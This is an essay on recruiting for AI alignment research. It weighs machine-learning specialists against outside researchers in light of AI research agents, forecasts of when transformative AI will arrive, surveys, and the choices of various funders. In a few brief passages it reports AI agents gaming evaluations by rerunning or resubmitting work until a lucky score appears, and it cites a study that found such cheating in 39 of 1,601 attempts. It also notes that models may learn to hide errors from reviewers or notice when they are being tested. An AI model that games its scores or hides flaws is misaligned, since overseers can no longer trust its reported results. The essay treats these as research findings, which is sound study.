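Engineering skill is becoming less scarce. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI, and increasingly have AI test and check it. An economist who wants to run an experiment on a language model therefore needs much less training than in 2022, when many PIBBSS fellows had trouble with the tools.

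Machine learning specialists keep part of their advantage, because somebody has to notice when an experiment is too small or when an AI agent has rerun it until a good result came up by chance. A newcomer who delegates all the coding might miss these problems. But other fields also teach people to be suspicious of lucky results, and an experimental physicist or a medical statistician may be better at catching them than an engineer who has spent years trying to raise benchmark scores.

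Outside knowledge is getting easier to get too, since language models have been trained on physics and economics textbooks. On their own, agents tend to repeat popular ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. When another model rejected ideas that weren't new enough, the agents' winning method scored 64 out of 100 for novelty, compared with 39 before and 36 for the human ideas. But more novel methods weren't reliably better. The more novel method did worse on flattery, though on a different problem it did much better in a behavioural test.

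The director can use a model to check whether she needs an outside researcher. Before interviewing a biologist, she could ask it for 20 ways biology might help with alignment, then show the candidate the list. A candidate who can explain why 18 of them won't work, and which of the other two to try first, knows something the model didn't provide. If the candidate's own proposal is already on the list, they may still be a good hire, but not for their knowledge of biology.

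The ability to prove theorems is becoming a weaker reason to hire a mathematician. It is still worth hiring one to choose definitions, decide which theorems would matter, and recognise when a result doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

People who are good at posing problems and judging answers gain the most from AI that does research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, and might help design better tests of honesty.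 Philosophers might help judge arguments that no benchmark can score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment needs so much of this judgement. A company can measure directly whether a model has become better at coding, but researchers have only indirect evidence of whether a powerful model is safe, and they have to judge how much that evidence shows. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make all ten wrong.

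Agents could make such errors harder to find. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues propose research in which outside experts would be useful straight away. Non-experts would judge work in an unfamiliar field with help from AI, and experts in that field would check their judgments. A chemist could do this without knowing anything about neural networks.

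Any of these skills could become less scarce. The Decoder reports, citing Anthropic, that people now make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in the company's incremental research. Those may be the important decisions, but the share could keep falling. Models have also improved since the studies by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues. The director should expect to repeat this assessment at every review.

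### Revising lead time and output

Research agents shorten the lead time most for outside researchers who have to learn to run experiments. The table shows how the earlier estimates change if agents cut the time those newcomers spend learning the tools from 3–6 months to 1–2 months, and cut the time everyone needs for a first result by a third.

| | Lead time before (months) | Lead time with agents (months) | Useful months by end of January 2029 |
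|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning specialist | 6–13 | 5–11 | 18, up from 16 |
| Outsider using own methods | 7–20 | 6–16 | 15, up from 12 |
| Outsider learning to run experiments | 10–25 | 7–17 | 14, up from 8 |

The outsider who learns to run experiments would then do nearly 80% as much useful work as the specialist by early 2029, up from about half. The size of the cuts is a guess, but agents don't shorten the three to five months that newcomers spend waiting for a mentor, so that wait becomes a larger share of everyone's lead time. Recruiting mentors in advance might now save more time than teaching people to code.

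Using AI agents to raise output changes the best division of posts between specialists and outside researchers only if one group gains more than the other. In the earlier worked example, an outside researcher with the same one-year lead time as a specialist would be just as valuable if their yearly output rose from 0.5 to about 0.67 under either paradigm. That seems achievable for someone who poses good problems and lets agents do the experiments, but not for someone whose main contribution is knowledge that a model already has.

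The director also has to consider that AI that does research, while making newcomers useful sooner, may shorten the time in which their own work matters much. The formula counted every year up to the deadline, even when the deadline was 19 years away. If agents can do nearly all alignment research five years from now, human work after that adds little, even if the deadline is in 2045. Counting only the first five years in the worked example, with the corrected figures for outside researchers, raises the specialist's advantage from 41% to 71%, because lead time takes up a larger share of a shorter career.

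### Making a programme easy to hand over

A theorist who may not have time to finish should write for a capable reader who wasn't involved in the work. That means stating the problem without relying on private conversations, defining what would count as a solution, and recording which attempts failed and how thorough they were. The record of failed attempts is especially useful because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned good ideas after poor tests. One commenter on Nesov's post suggests working out how people could verify an approach, and whether it can work at all, before handing over the rest.

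The results should also be easy to check and hard to fake. Chen and colleagues scored each method on several benchmarks and hid another from the agents, because methods the agents developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of it by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Good scores in a small experiment may not be enough to justify a handover either. In an earlier project at Anthropic, two researchers spent a week on ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. AI agents reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the agents' method on a production model. A handover plan should include at least one test under realistic conditions.

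Some useful work needs to start before capable agents arrive, because they won't be able to speed it up. A commenter compares alignment with research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data on slow processes. A study of how people's trust in an AI adviser changes over two years will take two years whoever runs it. Agents can analyse the data in 2028 only if someone, such as a psychologist, starts the study now.

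To test whether a programme is ready, the director could give the same problem to two sets of agents every six months, one with the researcher's notes and one without, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing which agents had the notes. This could cost a few thousand dollars for a small project. If the notes help, the researcher is producing something that agents can use. If both sets do equally well, the researcher should move on to a problem that agents can't yet start by themselves. If both fail, the director can ask the researcher to break off a smaller piece with a clearer answer and try again.

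## Whether strategists' timelines predict whom they recruit

The simple argument about whom the director should hire also implies a prediction about people who already make such decisions. If they reason this way, those who expect transformative AI soon should want a larger share of machine-learning specialists than those who expect it late. People who think deep learning will last should also want more specialists.

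Knowing whether strategists' timelines predict whom they recruit would help the director weigh her colleagues' conflicting advice about hiring. If timelines explain most of the conflict, she can allow for each person's timeline. If something else explains it, she should ask about that instead.

Even if people follow the argument, the effect may be small. In the worked example, raising the chance of a three-year deadline from 10% to 50% increased specialists' share by only one or two posts out of ten. Two strategists who disagree that much about timelines probably also disagree about other things that matter as much. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly, but two surveys of people in AI safety come fairly close to doing so.

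### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees before the event. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work.

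The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer. But respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while the rest leaned substantially towards fewer.

In this group, then, timelines were related to views about resources. But resources for misaligned AI could pay for an engineer, a philosopher or a lobbyist, and the organisers didn't ask which respondents had in mind. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to give a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (a correlation of −0.25, which with 59 people falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). They may have wanted more work on misaligned AI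 because they thought it more dangerous, regardless of when it arrived.

Respondents also chose up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 who answered, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which put it tenth. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. The published results don't break these answers down by timeline. They also don't show that leaders think technical research is unimportant, since someone might value it highly but think it already has enough resources. A commenter pointed out a similar ambiguity in the question about dangers, because some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one.

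The commenter also objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought and had given them memos promoting some of its priorities. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. A more serious problem for the director is that people who expect AGI in 2080 rarely become leaders in AI safety. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of the median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. That was a harder milestone, but the spread was far wider than the five years covered by the middle half of answers at the summit. If nearly everyone in a sample has similar timelines, timelines can't explain much of their disagreement.

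The survey's one clear opinion about recruitment came from a respondent who wanted to attract more experienced people who could start and lead organisations. The respondent also complained that most fellowships work as internship programmes for AI companies. This opinion is about seniority, and someone could hold it whatever their timeline and whichever discipline they wanted to recruit from.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

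The other survey did include questions about disciplines. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop of AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, describe answers from about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited almost all respondents through the forum LessWrong, and AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* offered a donation to charity for each completed form. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer.

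More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field, though they had expected others to be lukewarm. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did.

The two majorities may consist of different people, so these results don't show that researchers want more disciplines because they think there is time. If 55 people out of 100 want a more multidisciplinary field and 60 expect no AGI within five years, anywhere from 15 to 55 could hold both views. If the views were unrelated, about 33 would hold both.

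The closest thing to a test in the write-up is a set of choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Respondents who preferred the earlier money were slightly more likely to see promise in theoretical alignment research. Berg and colleagues suggest that such people may feel less urgency about alignment and so be more willing to support work with no immediate use. This reading is strained, because someone who wants $50 today doesn't necessarily expect AI to arrive late. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and it was one of many comparisons, so the director can ignore it.

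AE Studio's published data make a better test possible. The *Alignment survey dashboard* repository contains the anonymised answers and analysis code, so anyone could compare people's answers about AGI within five years with their answers about a multidisciplinary field. They could also use the answers on whether alignment researchers need a background in computing, mathematics, physics, engineering or something similar. That question is closer to a hiring decision, though it groups physicists with programmers.

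With about 125 people, an analyst would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 and would probably miss a much weaker one. The analyst should also check whether the result holds among experienced researchers. One respondent said afterwards that he wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher and had taken part mainly for the donation to AI Safety Camp, a training programme. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Experience does seem to affect some answers. About 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or slowing AI, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

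Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Someone who expected AGI in 2031 and someone who expected it in 2090 would both have disagreed that it would arrive within five years. Survey respondents can also favor a more multidisciplinary field without giving anything up, whereas the director has to turn down an engineer to hire an economist. The five years end in spring 2029, and many forecasters now think quite differently about that date than they did at the time of the survey.

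More surveys won't help much unless they cover both timelines and recruitment. *Expert Survey* (2025) had 53 experts rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research by importance and tractability. Its abstract reports high ratings for early warning and monitoring of AI risks, but no comparison with the experts' timelines.

### Where the money and the posts went

Funding and hiring decisions are better evidence than survey answers, though there are few public cases. One that seems to fit the prediction is the $25,000 that Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS in 2024 through the funding platform Manifund. He explained that PIBBSS mainly supports basic research, some of which is unlikely to produce useful results. He thought such research might be critical if alignment proved harder or AGI arrived later than he expected, or if AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

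Only the last of these reasons concerns timelines, and it links a later deadline to researchers from other disciplines. But Kidd made a small grant to prepare for a later deadline that he didn't expect, so a survey that compared his median date with his grant might count him as a counterexample. He thought that MATS, whose technical research was about half basic and half applied, had the better portfolio overall. He also gave only the minimum that PIBBSS had asked for, and doubted that it made much difference to so large a budget.

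Kidd's talk slides, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, match kinds of work to three possible futures. For a future where private companies build AGI, he lists governance, evaluations, information security and safety teams inside the companies. For one where governments take over, he lists international coalition-building and open-source alignment research. For one where progress stalls in an "AGI winter", he adds "provably safe AI" and keeps everything else. More time therefore only adds to his list, which is a weaker version of the simple argument.

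The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, is a clear counterexample. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also made some of its researchers more inclined to believe that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. Under the simple argument, a short timeline and a stable paradigm favour hiring machine-learning specialists.

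MIRI concluded instead that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and prioritized policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the institute had become more hopeful, relatively speaking, about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) had a communications team of about seven and was looking for people with policy experience and writers who could explain technical ideas. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

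A shortage of money doesn't explain this. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the institute roughly tripled its reserves after a fundraiser and two further gifts worth $12.9 million. A median of nine years doesn't explain it by itself either.

Some people who had heard the same reasoning disagreed with the decision. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, wrote in a footnote to the update that she thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for experimental work, partly to support regulation. A commenter on the update thought ten years might be enough to solve alignment, perhaps with time to spare. He estimated that only ten to 20 people had tried to find their own approach to the problem, and that many of them thought alike. He compared them to the physicists who had many of the ideas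 behind special relativity but couldn't give up absolute rest, and he wanted more people with unrelated ways of thinking. Planning for roughly a decade, MIRI chose campaigners, Thiergart wanted experimenters, and the commenter wanted original theorists.

### Two British programmes

UK AISI's Alignment Project has the broadest mix of disciplines in this group, and its leaders haven't based it on a particular timeline. In the talk behind *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Geoffrey Irving argued that planning for superintelligence is wise even if people disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive. He wants to bring in new disciplines because people have tried so few approaches, and that reason doesn't depend on a timeline or a paradigm shift.

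Irving wants to combine methods for supervising AI by its outputs with methods for looking inside it. The methods for looking inside include ideas from physics and several branches of mathematics, but most are ways of understanding neural networks. He is recruiting outside researchers largely to study the current paradigm, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the simple argument.

The project still includes machine learning, though. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that three of its machine-learning researchers had won a grant to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The grant pays five people for two years, so it should produce results by early 2028, regardless of anyone's forecasts for 2040. The UK government also chose advisers from both machine learning and other fields, including the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter and the cryptographer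 Shafi Goldwasser.

The list of winners can't show how strongly the project prefers outside researchers, because a funder can choose only from the people who apply. UK AISI received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and chose 60. If two-thirds of both the applicants and the winners came from outside machine learning, the project would have shown no preference. Measuring a preference would require the success rate for each discipline.

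The other programme is Safeguarded AI, which Nora Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann explains in her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical settings. AI would produce work that people could check with mathematical models and proofs. One part of the programme developed the mathematics and software, and another was supposed to fund a dedicated machine-learning team.

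ARIA gave no date for AGI, but in its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* it planned for the machine-learning team to work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027. A deadline that near should favour people who already know how to train models.

ARIA cancelled the team shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in an interview with ARIA (2025). The last four or five frontier models had convinced him that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He therefore thought a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began, and that he would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process straight away.

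ARIA then expanded the mathematical part of the programme and has since begun to move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists an earlier call for researchers in economics, law, politics and the social sciences to study how society could govern the technology. So when ARIA came to expect faster progress, it spent less on machine-learning specialists. This is the best public example of a changed forecast leading to a changed recruitment plan, but the plan changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

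The table compares these cases with Google DeepMind's safety plan, which assumes that current methods will last beyond 2030.

| Who | Date | View of the paradigm | Recruits | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd's grant to PIBBSS | More time than he expects | Not a stated reason | Mostly outside researchers | His reasoning does, his own timeline doesn't |
| MIRI | Median of 9 years in autumn 2023 | Perhaps few or no new algorithms needed | Communicators and policy specialists | No |
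| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Left open | Mostly studies neural networks | Many disciplines, including machine learning | Can't tell on date, no on paradigm |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | No date for AGI, but a planned end in late 2027 | Expects rapid progress with current models | Mathematicians and applied researchers, after dropping a machine-learning team | No, the reverse |
| Google DeepMind | Very capable AI plausible by 2030 | Current methods continue | No hiring figures, but a plan built on machine learning | Yes, for approach |

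Five cases are too few to estimate how often the prediction holds, and they aren't independent. Ammann has led both PIBBSS and Safeguarded AI, and ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's partners. But the cases do show that a strategist's timeline is a poor guide to whom they will recruit.

### What else could explain the pattern

How hard people expect alignment to be seems to explain more. In his talk, Irving described two possible worlds, modelled on the five in a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, which differ in their answers to basic questions about computation. In "Adversaria", a capable AI will find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they wanted. A safety method has to work in the worst case, and a partial solution may be dangerous because people will trust it. In "Basinland", training can settle into good or bad regions of behaviour.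 Developers need only get close to a good region, and automated methods and AI systems can do the rest. Several partial solutions can also add up to a complete one.

Nobody knows whether Adversaria or Basinland is closer to the truth, and how developers train and deploy AI may help determine which it is. Adversaria would require a security mindset, a much deeper theory of intelligence and more time. That would suggest hiring cryptographers and complexity theorists, along with people who can persuade governments to provide the time. Basinland would suit engineers who can try things, measure the results and combine whatever works.

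Most of the cases make more sense in these terms. MIRI thinks we live in something like Adversaria and that there is too little time to develop the theory this would require, so it tries to buy time. DeepMind's plan, which layers imperfect safeguards, is reasonable for Basinland. Kidd donated partly as insurance against alignment being harder than he expects. Irving doesn't know which world he is in, and he recommends techniques that would be useful in both.

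A belief that alignment is hard can explain both hiring theorists and giving up on theory, so it predicts whom a strategist will recruit only when combined with a timeline. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should hire theorists if they expect to have 20 years to work on it, and campaigners if they expect five. Timelines might therefore have a large effect that a survey of technical hiring would miss, because people with the shortest timelines would have stopped hiring any technical researchers.

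Recruitment also depends on what other funders already cover. Kidd said that PIBBSS's strategy made a lot of sense once he considered the research that AI companies and MATS were already doing. He also noted that large funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, personally preferred theory that researchers could quickly test on current models, but he thought MIRI's change of strategy strengthened the case for PIBBSS to host work that didn't fit this preference. UK AISI counts £5.6 million from OpenAI in the Alignment Project's budget. OpenAI can hire machine-learning specialists itself, so it has more to gain from helping someone else find cryptographers and economists.

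The calculation for a single funder implied that two funders with identical timelines could reasonably recruit opposite kinds of people. Such differences are enough to hide any simple relationship between funders' timelines and the disciplines they recruit from.

An organisation's size and type may also affect whom it recruits. In his slides, Kidd divides researchers into connectors, who create new paradigms; iterators, who develop existing ones; and amplifiers, who help projects grow. He thinks that safety teams at AI companies mostly need iterators, while technical organisations of ten to 30 people need amplifiers even more than iterators. None of the organisations on his list needs connectors most. A director with 20 staff might therefore want a good research manager whether she expected AGI in 2029 or 2045.

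The kind of research people favor might also influence their timelines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie suspected theorists of motivated reasoning, which could affect timelines too. A mathematician whose theory needs 15 years has a reason to find long timelines convincing, and an engineer who can start tomorrow has a reason to prefer short ones. A survey would then show the correlation that the simple argument predicts, even if nobody had used a timeline to make a decision.

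MIRI doesn't fit this explanation well, because its researchers had spent years on alignment theory and then adopted a view that made their own skills less useful. But they had already lost faith in one line of research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the engineering-heavy work MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. People may find it easier to conclude there is no time for research after their own research has disappointed them.

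Most of AE Studio's respondents wrongly thought that their colleagues expected AGI within five years. A researcher seeking a grant, or a small funder hoping that a larger one will take over a project, might plan for the timeline they believe others hold. Their own timeline would then predict very little about whom they recruit.

ARIA's decision involves a different mechanism. A short timeline counts against newcomers, but it also means that AI will soon do more of the specialists' work. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

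### A survey that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to survey people who fill posts or award grants. They would ask each person how likely a deadline is in each of several periods, how likely a paradigm shift is by each deadline, how hard they expect alignment to be, and what they think other funders believe and support. They would also record the person's training and the size of their organisation. Then they would ask the person to divide ten new posts between machine-learning specialists, researchers from other disciplines, and people who work on policy or communication. The last group is needed so that someone who reasons as MIRI does can answer accurately.

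The survey should ask about approaches as well as disciplines. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, as a bet on longer timelines. Yet most of its researchers are machine-learning specialists. A funder who expects short timelines might drop this approach and hire other machine-learning specialists instead, and answers to a question about disciplines alone would not show the change.

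Comparing people with each other would still not be enough. Suppose a survey compares two groups of 30 people with different timelines. If their timelines make their answers differ by an average of one post out of ten, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 posts, the survey would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. If it did detect one, the people with short timelines might also be more pessimistic, younger or better at programming, which could explain the difference instead.

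The researchers could get around this by giving everybody imaginary situations and changing the details at random.

| Detail | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Early 2029 | End of 2040 |
| Paradigm | Current methods | A fundamentally new kind of AI |
| Difficulty | Partial solutions add up | Any gap is fatal |
| Rest of the field | 90% machine-learning specialists | 50% machine-learning specialists |

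These details combine to make 16 situations. Each person could divide the posts in four situations, chosen to include both versions of every detail. Comparing each person's answers with one another removes the effect of their training and temperament. If individual changes had a standard deviation of two posts, a study of 60 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.7 posts.

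If people gave specialists more posts when the deadline was 2029, timelines would matter to their reasoning. Dates would matter less than the simple argument claims if people changed the allocation only when the difficulty or the rest of the field changed. The most revealing result would be that people's own timelines matched their choices but changing the imaginary deadline made no difference. That would suggest they had picked a timeline to suit their preferences, or that something else had shaped both.

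People might also answer as they think a sensible strategist should. The researchers could guard against this by checking whom the same people hired over the next two years, and by repeating the survey to see whether changes in timelines came before changes in hiring. The next year is a good time to do this because METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic led some forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply, while others may not have changed theirs at all. If timelines drive recruitment, the job adverts of those who changed their dates should change more than those of the others.

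Somebody could add a short version to an existing poll. In CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, respondents already say how likely they think various disputed claims about alignment are, and CaML plans to compare the community's answers with a panel's. Respondents are told to read most claims about the future as covering roughly the next two years, so the added questions would have to specify a later date.

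Before her next round of hiring, the director can ask each of her advisers to divide the ten posts twice, first assuming a deadline in 2029 and then one in 2040. If an adviser gives the same answer both times, the director should stop discussing timelines with them and ask how hard they think alignment is and who else is already working on it.
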